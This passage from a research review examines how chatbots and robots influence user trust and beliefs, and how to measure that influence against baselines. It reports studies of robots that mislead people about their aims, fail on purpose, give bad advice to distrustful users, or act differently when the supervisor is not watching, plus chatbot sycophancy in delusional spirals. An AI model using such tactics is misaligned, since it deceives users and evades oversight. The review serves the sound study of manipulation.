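One response to these failures is to build better simulators. Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *HUMANLM* that training a model to imitate people's words teaches it their style more than their thinking. For example, the model may learn that a user likes emojis but miss that she opposes a policy.

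Their method trains a model to describe the state of mind behind a reply along six dimensions: belief, goal, emotion, value, stance and communication style. Given a news story and a user's profile, for example, the model might write "empathy toward victims" for emotion. A second language model scores several such descriptions by how well each fits what the user actually wrote. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring descriptions more likely. Once trained, the model reasons about the user's state of mind before it writes a reply.

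Across six collections of real comments, reviews, emails and chats, HUMANLM improved on the best alternative by an average of 16.3%. In a live test, 111 people answered a Reddit post and compared their answer with simulated ones. About 56% found HUMANLM's answer mostly similar or nearly identical to their own, compared with 45% for the best alternative.

However, the absolute scores were low. HUMANLM averaged 13.2%, and for conversations with AI assistants, the case closest to manipulation by a chatbot, it scored 6.1%, compared with 5.8% for the best alternative. Wu and colleagues used different language models as judges in training and testing, which reduces the circularity but doesn't remove it.

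The judge inferred the mental states from replies, and many states of mind could lead to the same reply. Wang and colleagues state that the mental states in their own simulator are variables for controlling it, not measurements of a real person's mind. A definition of manipulation that used such a state would have the right mathematical form, but researchers would still have to show that a variable such as "trusts the assistant" changes when a real user's trust changes.

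### Correcting simulations with human data

Hullman and colleagues distinguish two ways to justify relying on simulated participants. In the first, heuristic validation, researchers show that a model matches people in one setting and then use it in a related setting without human data. In one study that Hullman and colleagues review, models given long interviews with 1,000 people reproduced their survey answers 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. But even a close match in one setting can't rule out systematic errors in the next, so Hullman and colleagues consider this approach unsuitable for confirming a hypothesis.

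Statistical calibration instead combines many simulated responses with a smaller number of human ones from the same study. A simple version is

estimate = average simulated change + average of (real change − simulated change),

where the second average covers only the conversations that real people had and the model also simulated. Suppose 10,000 simulated users move by 12 points on average. In 300 conversations with real people, the people moved by 8 points, and the simulator predicted 12. The corrected estimate is 12 − 4 = 8 points. As long as the 300 people are a random sample of the relevant population, a bad simulator makes this estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

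The gain in precision depends on how well the simulator predicts individuals. If its predictions correlate with real changes at *r*, the best possible correction multiplies the variance of the estimate from human data alone by 1 − *r*². With a correlation of 0.46, the highest overall figure in PUPPET, 300 people would give about the same precision as 380 people without the simulator.

Calibration also corrects only the quantity that researchers measured in people. If 2% of users are especially vulnerable, a random sample of 300 people will include about six of them, too few to correct the simulator's predictions for that group. An average correction also can't show whether a particular message manipulated a particular user.

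### Screening before tests with people

Hullman and colleagues describe a more modest, exploratory use, in which researchers simulate a study first to find problems and choose which hypotheses to test with people. A developer could likewise run thousands of simulated conversations, pick out the most worrying ones and test similar conversations on real participants. Kirk and colleagues' results give some support for using simulated users to compare whole chatbots, since both kinds of simulation ranked the two best-liked versions above the other two.

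If a chatbot learns to exploit simulated users during screening, developers have reason to examine its training, even if real users might have resisted. Finding no exploitation is much weaker evidence that the chatbot is safe, because a simulated user that corrects false beliefs may not respond to tactics that work on people. Follow-up tests with people can catch some of what the simulation missed, but deliberately exposing vulnerable people to a chatbot that may manipulate them would be hard to justify.

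## Rapport and trust as states an assistant can change

The simulated users in *Mind2Dialogue* had an entry for trust, which could change with each of the assistant's replies. People give more weight to a message when they trust its source, so an assistant that raises a user's trust can make its later messages more persuasive without changing their wording.

*Verification Without Distrust* (2026) cites Lee and See's definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve a goal under uncertainty. Reliance is a choice, such as following the agent's advice, and rapport is a feeling of being liked and understood. A patient may trust a surgeon she finds cold, or feel rapport with a doctor whose diagnosis she doubts. She may also rely on the only pharmacist in town without trusting him. Researchers can't read trust directly from a chat log because, as *Signals, Evidence, and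 Context* (2026) points out, the log records what users say next but mostly not their private beliefs or later decisions.

### A robot that carries one plate

Roboticists built trust into formal models before chatbots were in wide use. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) describes a game in which the robot knows the human's goal, but the human doesn't know the robot's.

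In their example, a human and a robot set a table over two rounds. In each round, at most one of them can carry plates, and no more than two. At the end, each earns 1 point for every plate on the table. The robot loses 0.2*u*² points for carrying *u* plates in a round, and the human loses 0.25*u*². The human doesn't know the figure 0.2 and has to infer it from the robot's actions.

If the robot brings only one plate in the first round, the human may conclude that its cost for bringing plates is high, because a robot that wasn't trying to influence anyone would leave the second plate behind only if its cost were above 1/3. A trusting human reasons this way and carries two plates herself in the second round. A rational human also considers that the robot may be holding back to influence her. The table compares these two with a human who knows the robot's cost and one who believes whatever the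 robot wants her to.

| Human model | Robot's plates | Human's plates | Robot's reward | Human's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the robot's cost | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 2.4 | 4 |
| Believes whatever suits the robot | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Trusting | 1, 0 | 0, 2 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Rational, expects a low cost | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 2.4 | 4 |
| Rational, thinks any cost up to 1.5 equally likely | 1, 0 | 0, 2 | 2.8 | 2 |

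A human who trusts the robot loses 2 points by doing so if she initially expects the robot's cost to be low. If she has no idea what the cost is, she does no better by being rational than by trusting. The rational human understands the robot's incentive and still acts in its favour, like the judge who knows the prosecutor's strategy.

Losey and Sadigh show that a robot facing a trusting human solves an ordinary Markov decision process. The state contains the number of plates, the human's own costs and her belief about the robot's objective, which the robot's actions can change. Her trust is a fixed assumption in the human model, not part of the state. She assumes that the robot acts as if she already knew its objective.

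The researchers tested a related strategy on ten volunteers, who shared control of a simulated pendulum with a robot. In five trials the robot always helped to keep the pendulum upright, and in five it began by unbalancing it so that the person would take over. When the robot unbalanced the pendulum, people applied control significantly more of the time, but the pendulum stayed upright for less time. Their average agreement that the robot wanted the pendulum upright also fell from 5.6 to 3.45 on a seven-point scale, yet they felt they understood both robots about equally well. The study shows that a robot can mislead people about its aims without their noticing, but it is small, and the researchers wrote the unbalancing rule by hand instead of deriving it from the game.

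### Trust inside the state

*Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) models a person's trust in a robot as a hidden variable from 1 to 7 that can change. The robot clears bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table, and the person can step in whenever it reaches for something. The robot has to infer the person's trust from whether they step in. Trust tends to rise when the robot succeeds and fall when it fails.

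Trust determines how likely the person thinks the robot is to succeed with each object. If that probability is *b*, the person lets the robot continue with probability

1 / (1 + e⁻ᵛ), where v = *b* × (reward for success) + (1 − *b*) × (reward for failure).

Moving the glass safely earns 3 points and breaking it loses 9. Someone who thinks the robot has a 0.9 chance of success lets it continue with probability 0.86. If they think the chance is 0.7, that probability falls to 0.35.

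A robot that plans ahead therefore starts with the bottles, which carry no penalty if dropped, and moves the glass once the person trusts it more. In an online experiment with 201 people, this robot earned significantly more than one that began with the glass, and people stepped in 31% less often when it reached for the glass. The evidence that trust explains people's choices was weaker. The model with trust had two coefficients for each object instead of one, but it fitted earlier data only slightly better than the model without trust.

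Chen and colleagues also simulated a robot that was 90% likely to drop the glass and could fail on purpose. When its partner seemed too trusting, the best plan was to fail deliberately with the bottles, so that the person would step in to save the glass. A robot that instead tried to maximise trust earned less reward.

A planner's assumptions about how people respond to advice can also affect whether it manipulates trust. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated a robot that advises someone whether to wear protective gear. When the planner assumed that distrustful people ignore advice, the robot recommended what it judged best. When it assumed that they do the opposite of what they are told, the robot deliberately gave bad advice to people who had little trust in it, using their distrust to steer them.

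Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *Trust-Aware Planning*, modelled a supervisor who can choose to watch a robot work or leave it alone. The states are levels of trust, and the supervisor watches with probability ω, which falls as trust rises. The robot can follow a costly plan that the supervisor expects, which raises trust by one level, or a cheaper plan that looks wrong. With the cheaper plan, trust

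- rises with probability 1 − ω, because the supervisor didn't watch and learns only that the robot finished the job;
- stays the same with probability ω*p*;
- falls with probability ω(1 − *p*).

The number *p* is higher when the plan is closer to what the supervisor expects. The cost of a plan is an average of its watched and unwatched costs, weighted by ω. A watched plan that looks wrong has a higher cost because the supervisor may stop it.

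In a simulated Mars mission with four levels of trust, ω fell from 1 at the lowest level to 0.24 at the highest, and *p* was 0 for the lower-cost plan. The best policy followed the expected plan at the three lowest levels and the lower-cost plan at the highest. Its long-run cost from the lowest level was 179, compared with 416 for always following the expected plan.

Zahedi and colleagues recruited 79 people, mostly students, to supervise a robot for ten rounds. They could watch it or label images for extra points. When the robot followed a policy of this kind, trust in the last round averaged 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.55 when it chose plans at random and 0.39 when it always used the more efficient plan. Both differences were significant. However, the researchers excluded anyone who had watched three rounds or fewer, which may have removed the most trusting participants.

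The robot in this model always completes its task, so a supervisor who stops watching loses nothing. Zahedi and colleagues note that if the robot might be wrong, the model would need a penalty for failing while unobserved. Without that penalty, the model also describes a swindler who promptly repays several small loans to gain trust and then disappears with a large one.

### How trust changes the effect of a sentence

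In conversation, trust affects how much a claim changes someone's belief. Suppose a user thinks the assistant is right with probability *t* and updates her beliefs like the naive house buyer in Abdulhai and colleagues' model, for whom *t* was 0.95. Each assertion then multiplies her odds that the claim is true by *t*/(1 − *t*), which is 1.5 when *t* is 0.6 and 9 when *t* is 0.9. If she gives a claim a 0.3 chance of being true, hearing the assistant assert it raises her belief to 0.39 when *t* is 0.6 and to 0.79 when *t* is 0.9.

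Now suppose one friendly message raises *t* from 0.6 to 0.9, and the assistant's reward is the user's final belief in the claim. With only one message left, the assistant should assert the claim, because a friendly message would leave her belief at 0.3. With two messages left, asserting the claim twice raises her belief to 0.49, if she treats the second assertion as new evidence, while a friendly message followed by one assertion raises it to 0.79. As with the calm user and the inflammatory posts, planning one step further ahead makes it worthwhile to change the person first. The higher trust also carries over to every later claim.

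The measures of deception in dialogue would miss the friendly message. The user's belief is still 0.3 after it, so her belief misalignment hasn't changed, and a fact-checker would find no false claim in it. The measures would then attribute the whole shift in her belief to the next message, even though the shift mostly depended on the friendly one.

Representing trust with a single variable *t* simplifies it, since someone may trust a chatbot about recipes but not about tax. The example also assumes that friendliness raises *t*, which researchers have to test with real people.

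### Trust and accuracy

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn how accurate an assistant is. Participants answered 30 questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with an assistant. The assistant argued for the correct answer always, half the time or never, depending on the condition.

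When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, the accurate assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21%. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and Jones and colleagues concluded that the assistant's record of accuracy made no difference. People tended to rely on the assistant from the start and relied on it less only after seeing evidence that it was wrong. Flattery was the strategy most strongly associated with successful persuasion, although the researchers didn't assign it at random.

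In the example, *t* starts high and may stay high unless something outside the conversation corrects it. Many questions people ask chatbots, such as whether to forgive a brother, have no verifiable answer that could correct it.

### Four weeks with a friendlier chatbot

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied a chatbot's friendliness by training a steering vector, a list of numbers that makes the model warmer when added to its internal activations and colder when subtracted. Multiplying the vector by −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 gave five versions of the same Llama model. The warmer versions joked, expressed simulated emotions and confided in the user.

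The researchers randomly assigned 1,996 British adults to these versions for four weeks. Participants had a 5-to-10-minute conversation every weekday, some about personal matters and others about UK policy. A separate group of 1,506 people had one session and a follow-up about a month later. The table shows the average difference between the two warm versions and the two cold ones after repeated use, on scales from 0 to 100.

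| Outcome | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| Seeing the chatbot as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |
| Feeling that AI seems conscious | +11.0 |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Reliance on the chatbot | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| Finding the chatbot helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |

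Warmth clearly increased rapport but increased reliance only slightly. The reliance score covered both acting on the chatbot's information or advice and wanting to discuss problems with it between sessions, so some of the increase could reflect a wish for company.

At the steering strengths used in the trial, most of the chatbots' scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning and other abilities stayed within 2% to 5% of the unsteered model's. But steering toward warmth also made the model more sycophantic, so the trial can't separate the effect of a friendly manner from the effect of agreement.

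Attachment peaked at a moderate warmth setting of 0.5, and the warmest version of the chatbot put some people off. Having it remember earlier conversations mostly made no difference. Warmth had no discernible effect on emotional or social health over the month.

### Warmth and tailoring in one conversation

Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, tested whether warmth makes an assistant more persuasive by increasing trust. They had 407 British participants read about a fictional city's plan for flood barriers and decide whether to approve a budget that experts recommended for its risks. After questioning an assistant that argued against the experts, participants decided again.

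Every participant received the same arguments, but the presentation varied in a two-by-two design. The assistant's tone was either neutral or warm, with greetings, praise and emojis. Its explanations were either plain or contextualised with analogies from the participant's work, studies or hobbies.

The neutral assistant with plain explanations reduced confidence in the experts the most. On a 100-point scale, the reduction was about 7.2 points smaller with warmth alone, about 7.1 points smaller with contextualisation alone, and 3.6 points smaller with both, though this last difference could be due to chance. After the researchers adjusted for the length and readability of the answers, the interaction between warmth and contextualisation was significant, but their separate effects no longer were.

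Decisions hardly differed between the versions. Depending on the version, 54% to 60% of the people who first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation. The study had no group that reconsidered without an assistant, but only 9.5% of those who first rejected the budget later approved it.

Neither warmth nor contextualisation significantly changed trust. Yazan and colleagues then estimated how much of each style's effect on persuasion passed through trust. These indirect effects were −0.007 for warmth and −0.006 for contextualisation, compared with direct effects of about −0.15 on the same standardised scale, and neither indirect effect differed significantly from zero.

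People who considered the assistant more competent lost more confidence in the experts, while those who reported more emotional trust in it lost less, and the two associations were about equally strong. Participants rated their trust after making their decisions, so the ratings may partly reflect those decisions. People who reported knowing more about AI trusted the assistant's competence less but followed it more.

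These results count against the idea that any friendly touch raises trust and so makes arguments more persuasive. They don't show whether higher trust would make arguments more persuasive, because the greetings and emojis didn't raise trust. Kirk and colleagues did create rapport, but the outcomes in their table don't show whether it made a claim more convincing. A direct test would build rapport with one group over several weeks, then have a chatbot make the same unfamiliar claim to that group and a comparison group.

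### Bonds in harmful conversations

The strongest bonds appear in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026). The study examines 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who were psychologically harmed by using chatbots, according to them or a relative. A language model labelled the messages with 28 codes, such as romantic interest or a claim by the chatbot to be sentient. On a sample of 560 messages, the model's labels matched the researchers' majority label 78% of the time.

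All 19 users expressed friendship or romantic interest toward the chatbot. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, and 21.2% implied that the chatbot had feelings or was conscious. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express romantic interest within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to imply that it was sentient.

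Conversations tended to continue for more than twice as long after either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, and for more than 50% longer after the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. But a user who is already attached may both declare love and keep talking, so these correlations don't show that such messages prolonged the conversations.

The study also can't be used to estimate how often rapport leads to delusion. It had no comparison group of users who formed similar bonds without coming to harm, and Moore and colleagues excluded logs with no signs of delusion. The logs make it plausible that flattery and attachment reinforce each other. Chandra and colleagues, by contrast, simulated spirals in which flattery misled a user who had no feelings for the chatbot.

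### When raising trust is manipulation

An assistant can earn trust by being right about things the user can check, but it can also gain more trust than its accuracy justifies. Suppose 30% of claims of a certain kind are true and the assistant judges such claims correctly 60% of the time. Then 39% of the claims it asserts will be true. A user who knows the 30% figure, but believes the assistant is right 90% of the time because it is charming, will be 79% sure of each claim it asserts.

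Charm can also raise trust that is too low. If the assistant is right 90% of the time and a wary user trusts it at 0.6, a friendly manner may bring her to 0.9 and make her beliefs more accurate. This change would pass a test that only compares trust with accuracy. But according to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), research on automation counts trust as warranted only when the system's trustworthiness causes it. Here the friendly manner caused the increase, so the user's trust might stay at 0.9 even if an update made the assistant less accurate.

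The causal test fits better with Klenk's definition of manipulation as indifference to revealing reasons. Under this test, flattery would be a problem even when the flatterer happens to be reliable. However, a doctor whose kindness persuades a frightened patient to accept good advice could also fail the test. One way to excuse the doctor is to ask whether she would be as kind if she knew her advice was bad.

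The robot that fails on purpose is harder to judge. It lowers its partner's trust to a level that matches its ability with the glass, but it does this by faking evidence about its ability with bottles. The swindler poses the opposite problem, because the lender's trust is based on real repayments of every loan before the last. A definition can identify the swindler only if it covers the whole policy, including how the swindler uses the lender's trust after gaining it.

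Researchers usually test whether trust is warranted by varying a system's trustworthiness and seeing whether reliance changes. When Jones and colleagues did this, reliance changed with trustworthiness if people received feedback, but not if they didn't. Without feedback, even an accurate assistant may influence people for reasons other than its accuracy. Citations don't reliably solve this problem, since *Signals, Evidence, and Context* notes that they can increase trust even when they support a claim weakly.

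### Effects over months

Most experiments on persuasion by chatbots use one conversation with an unfamiliar assistant. Jones and colleagues point out that such experiments could underestimate the influence of an assistant people have grown attached to, or overestimate the influence of one whose mistakes they have learned to recognise. Even studies of trust and reliance typically take measurements right after people use the system, according to *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026).

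Some effects appeared only with repeated use. Four weeks with a warm chatbot raised people's belief that AI really is conscious by 4.9 points compared with a cold one, but a single session had no significant effect a month later. Intentions to seek AI companionship showed the same pattern. Participants weren't randomly assigned to one session or four weeks, so comparing those two groups gives weaker evidence than comparing warm and cold chatbots within each group.

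In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap had narrowed to 4 points. A developer who trained on first impressions would therefore overestimate how much people enjoy warmth in the long run. Sadness at the end of each week's conversations rose by an average of 1.9 points a week across all versions, and faster with warmer ones.

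Four weeks is too short a period to predict how sadness would change over a year. If sadness kept rising by 1.9 points a week, it would rise by 99 points in a year, almost the whole length of the scale. Most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the chatbot.

Longer studies lose participants. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with artificial characters, and contacted them again about a year later. Of these, 439 completed the second survey, and 108 of those had stopped using chatbots. The study's statistical correction for dropout relies on assumptions about why people left. The researchers also didn't assign anyone to use a companion, so people whose social lives were already changing may have turned to one for that reason.

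Companies could run longer experiments more easily than academics could, because they already assign users at random to different versions of their chatbots, as Meta did when it tested training on heart emojis. They could follow those users for a year and occasionally ask them to judge claims whose truth is known, including some the chatbot gets wrong. If users of a warmer version accepted more of the false claims than other users did, but no more of the true ones, its warmth would have made them more trusting without making them better informed.

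## What the user would have believed otherwise

Comparing a warmer chatbot with a cooler one measures the effect of warmth. It doesn't measure the effect of talking to a chatbot at all, because both groups talked to one. For that, researchers need to compare a user's belief after the conversation, b(chat), with her belief in some other case, b(base). Her influence score is then

b(chat) − b(base).

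Researchers can ask her for the first number. Unless the baseline is her own earlier opinion, the second is a belief she never formed.

In their 2024 framework, Carroll and colleagues judge influence against an inaction policy, and they accept that inaction is hard to define in practice. For a feed, one candidate is showing posts in order of date, since the posts exist whether or not a recommender ranks them. But a chatbot's answer doesn't exist until the chatbot writes it. If a user asks whether a lump needs a doctor and gets no reply, she'll probably ask someone else. A refusal can also influence her by suggesting that the subject is dangerous. Carroll and colleagues recommend more caution about influence where inaction is especially hard to define, but that is the case for most uses of chatbots.

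### One conversation, six baselines

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether her city should charge drivers to enter the centre. Her support is 40 out of 100 before the conversation and 70 after. The table gives invented results for six baselines. The middle four are averages for other people who also started at 40.

| Baseline | Support in the comparison case | Change attributed to the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
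| Her earlier belief | 40 | 30 |
| Silence | 43 | 27 |
| A neutral information sheet | 60 | 10 |
| A search engine | 62 | 8 |
| A balanced discussion with other people | 55 | 15 |
| What she endorses after learning how the chatbot influenced her | 65 | 5 |

The conversation is the same in every row.

The user's earlier belief is the easiest baseline to measure, and the only one of the first five that describes her rather than other people. *The Hidden Puppet Master* used it to measure belief change in advice conversations. But this baseline counts everything she learned as influence, along with any change that would have happened anyway.

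Using silence as the baseline, which researchers usually approximate with a conversation about something unrelated, removes the second problem. However, it credits or blames the chatbot for effects that any competent answer would have had, even though someone who asked a question would probably have gotten an answer somewhere.

### Sheets and search engines

An information sheet is a more realistic alternative, and using one as the comparison can reverse a result. *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,297 parents whose children were unvaccinated, or possibly unvaccinated, against human papillomavirus, a cause of cervical and other cancers. Some parents received no message, some read government health material for at least three minutes, and the rest talked for at least three minutes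 with one of two chatbots that encouraged vaccination. The parents then rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to vaccinate their child within a year.

| | Compared with no message | Compared with government material |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with its usual style | +12.1 | −1.4 (not significant) |
| Chatbot with short, conversational replies | +8.4 | −5.1 |

Both chatbots had a sizeable influence compared with no message, but one was not detectably more or less influential than the government's leaflet, and the other was less influential. After 45 days, only the leaflet still had a significant effect compared with no message, though the chatbots' results no longer differed significantly from the leaflet's.

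The leaflet wasn't neutral, since health agencies write such material to promote vaccination. Reading time also matters. Sehgal and colleagues mention another trial in which a chatbot did beat an official brochure, but parents spent much longer with the chatbot.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* compared conversations with the model to information cards that were also one-sided, so its odds ratios measure how much more the model persuaded people than one-sided cards did. The same conversations would probably have looked more influential if the cards had been balanced.

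Another possible baseline is a fixed message written by the same model, which shows how much the back-and-forth adds. In a study of 707 political issues, Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with GPT-4o moved opinion 2.9 points (41%) further than a fixed message did. That implies an effect of about 7 points for the message and 10 for the conversation, so most of the persuasion didn't depend on dialogue.

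Without a chatbot, many people would use a search engine. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had 1,147 people in Britain research political topics with either a chatbot or a search engine. Both groups came to believe true statements more and false ones less, by nearly the same amount. On the study's statistical scale, research had an effect of 0.26, and the estimated difference between the two tools was 0.02. But the uncertainty range for that difference was −0.09 to 0.13, so chatbots could still have an advantage of up to half the effect of research.

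Taylor and Richey's *AI chatbots and political learning* reports a similar pattern from two American experiments on crime rates and vaccine safety. People who used ChatGPT learned more than people who had no help, but their results mostly did not differ substantively from those of people who used Google.

Search is an imperfect baseline because it also influences its users. Carroll and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that search engines decide which options their users see. Luettgau and colleagues add that most search engines now include summaries written by AI. If a chatbot made the same errors as those summaries, it would seem to have no influence when compared with search.

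### Averages and individuals

Most of these comparisons also don't establish what this particular user would have believed. Suppose half the people who read the information sheet stay at 40 and the other half rise to 80, for an average of 60. If she is at 70 after using the chatbot, its influence appears to be 10 points. But its influence was 30 points if the sheet would have left her at 40, and −10 if the sheet would have raised her to 80, in which case the chatbot made her less enthusiastic than the sheet would have.

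Randomly assigning users to chatbots doesn't show what they would have believed after a different conversation, because users help produce the conversations they have. Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, imagine a therapist and an internet troll whom researchers assign to the same rude chatbot. The therapist calms the exchange, while the troll escalates it with an insult. Comparing everyone assigned to the rude chatbot with everyone assigned to a polite one gives the effect of the assignment but not of a rude conversation, since the people who had the rudest conversations were different to begin with.

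The effect of assignment is enough to apply a definition that judges a chatbot's whole policy, but not to determine whether the chatbot manipulated a particular user.

### Deliberative polls

Information sheets and search engines are used as baselines because people commonly use them, not because they are good influences. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) propose using the deliberative poll, which many people would consider a good influence. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens state their opinions, read balanced briefing material, discuss the issues in small groups, question experts who disagree with each other, and then state their opinions again.

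Hewitt and colleagues used the results of four American polls, held between 2019 and 2023, on 65 proposals about subjects such as taxes, voting, energy and the design of chatbots. They then had 4,088 Americans rate some of the same proposals from 0 to 10 before and after a conversation with one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The models had no instructions to persuade. A quarter of the participants talked about travel instead.

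Individual ratings changed by an average of 0.94 points on political proposals and 1.30 on proposals about AI, counting changes in either direction. For each proposal, Hewitt and colleagues compared the average change after the conversations with the average change in the poll. The two were positively related for the political proposals (p = 0.02) and those about AI (p = 0.01), and the pattern held within political parties and among people with similar starting opinions. They found no such relationship in the travel group, but that group was only a third as large as the other, so a relationship would have been harder to detect.

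Deliberation in the polls had also narrowed the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican by 0.31 points, but after the chatbot conversations the gap was essentially unchanged (+0.03). Opinions as a whole became slightly more spread out, though not significantly more than in the travel group (p = 0.07). Hewitt and colleagues suggest sycophancy as a possible reason, since a chatbot may agree with people more readily than a political opponent would.

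This baseline is attractive because people can accept it without agreeing on which way opinion should move, as long as they agree that the procedure is fair. But someone still has to choose what goes into the briefing material. Polls also go out of date, which is why Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration. No poll exists for private questions, such as whether to leave a job.

Comparing only the direction of change is also a lenient test. The user went from 40 to 70 and the discussion group from 40 to 55, so the chatbot would pass the test on this proposal even if it had persuaded her with invented traffic figures. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that similar changes can have different causes and advise developers not to train models to match the polls.

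### Asking the user

The last baseline in the table relies on the user's own judgement. One version is to ask for their consent beforehand. In 2023 Carroll and colleagues noted that someone can meaningfully ask a recommender to influence them, for example to learn more mathematics. They also suggested that a platform could ask people how much time they want to spend on it next month and take their answers into account.

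A person who asks for investment advice agrees to hear reasons that may change her mind, but not to be steered toward a product because it pays the adviser a commission. *The Hidden Puppet Master* treats a hidden aim like this, which the user hasn't consented to and has no reason to suspect, as central to manipulation. By contrast, a user who asks for the strongest case on one side has consented to a biased selection of evidence.

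Researchers can warn people in advance to find out what they believe when they understand the influence. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) compares people who received a general warning about AI persuasion with people who received none. In one of its experiments, a third group also learned the specific motives of the model they were about to talk to. This is close to informed consent, but it measures how people respond to a chatbot after being warned about it, not whether they would accept a change of mind that had already happened.

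For that, someone has to explain the influence to the user afterwards and let her revise her rating. In the table's example, she learns that the chatbot left out the cost to night-shift workers and lowers her support from 70 to 65. When buyers in the bookshop experiment learned its purpose, those whom a model had persuaded were slightly less likely to keep their book. An explanation can also overcorrect by leading people to discard good arguments along with bad ones, as the labels on manipulative replies may have done.

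A deeper problem with later endorsement is that the influence may have changed the person who endorses it. In an example from Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for junk food. The assistant has learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits, so it soothes her. Alice ends up truly satisfied with her unhealthy diet, and she might endorse what the assistant did even if she learned exactly what it was.

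Requiring prior consent would protect Alice, but it would also rule out the nudges that get Diana off the couch, because she refuses them beforehand even though she is glad of them later. A designer could require both prior consent and later endorsement. That would protect people from assistants like Alice's, but they would also miss some help they would have welcomed.

### When a good argument goes further than the baseline

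If developers penalise a chatbot for changing people's beliefs more than a baseline would, they may penalise it for teaching well. Suppose a student is 20% sure of a correct answer in physics. A textbook page, the baseline, would raise this to 60%, and an excellent tutor would raise it to 95%. The excellent tutor would be penalised 35 points, while a tutor who only read the page aloud would not be penalised. Hewitt and colleagues raise the same problem for their own benchmark. A chatbot might give people relevant information that the poll lacked and move them in the opposite direction, and they think it would be wrong to penalise that.

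When a question has a true answer, researchers can reward a model for moving the user's beliefs toward it. This works for the tutor, and consent also helps there because the student asked to learn. These solutions don't settle the congestion charge case, because the user's question has no true answer and she didn't say how far she was willing to have her view changed.

The more general reply is to judge how the chatbot changed her mind instead of how far. Suppose she ended at 70, 10 points above the readers of the information sheet, because the chatbot mentioned something the sheet left out, that the charge would pay for the bus she takes to work. That is a good reason for her to be more supportive. If the chatbot had instead moved her to 70 by telling her that the council was voting that night and she had to decide, when the vote was months away, its influence score would be the same. If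 it had used false figures to bring her to 60, where the sheet's readers ended, it would score zero.

One way to judge the process is to count manipulative cues, as Google DeepMind did. This requires no baseline, because whether a deadline is false doesn't depend on what the user ends up believing.

A baseline is again needed to measure how much the false deadline mattered. The natural one is the same conversation without the deadline. If similar users who hear everything else end at 63 on average, the deadline accounts for about 7 of the 30 points. This comparison doesn't depend on the quality of a leaflet, but it is harder to make when the suspect element also contains information, as appeals to guilt usually do.

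### Who chooses the baseline

A developer who picks the baseline also decides how much influence counts as normal. From the vaccine trial, a company could truthfully report either that its chatbot raised parents' intentions to vaccinate by 12 points or that it had no more effect than a leaflet. The company would prefer the first finding when selling the chatbot to a health service and the second when defending it before a regulator.

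Even without such motives, the choice involves a value judgement. Carroll and colleagues asked in 2023 what designers should do if people's views would become more left-wing, more right-wing or more polarised without the system. A chatbot that matched that trend would have no measured influence, while one that kept people's opinions the same would appear to be interfering. If a deliberative poll is used, the people who run it make the judgement instead, and they at least do not sell the chatbot.

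Developers could reduce the problem by naming their baselines before they collect data, letting outsiders choose at least one, and reporting the results for all of them. For the congestion charge, a developer who reports only the 10-point figure assumes that the 20 points an information sheet would have added are acceptable, whoever wrote the sheet. Reporting only the 30-point figure treats the opinion she held before asking as the one she should have kept. With both figures, readers can at least see that ordinary information could have produced much of the change, and ask what produced the rest.
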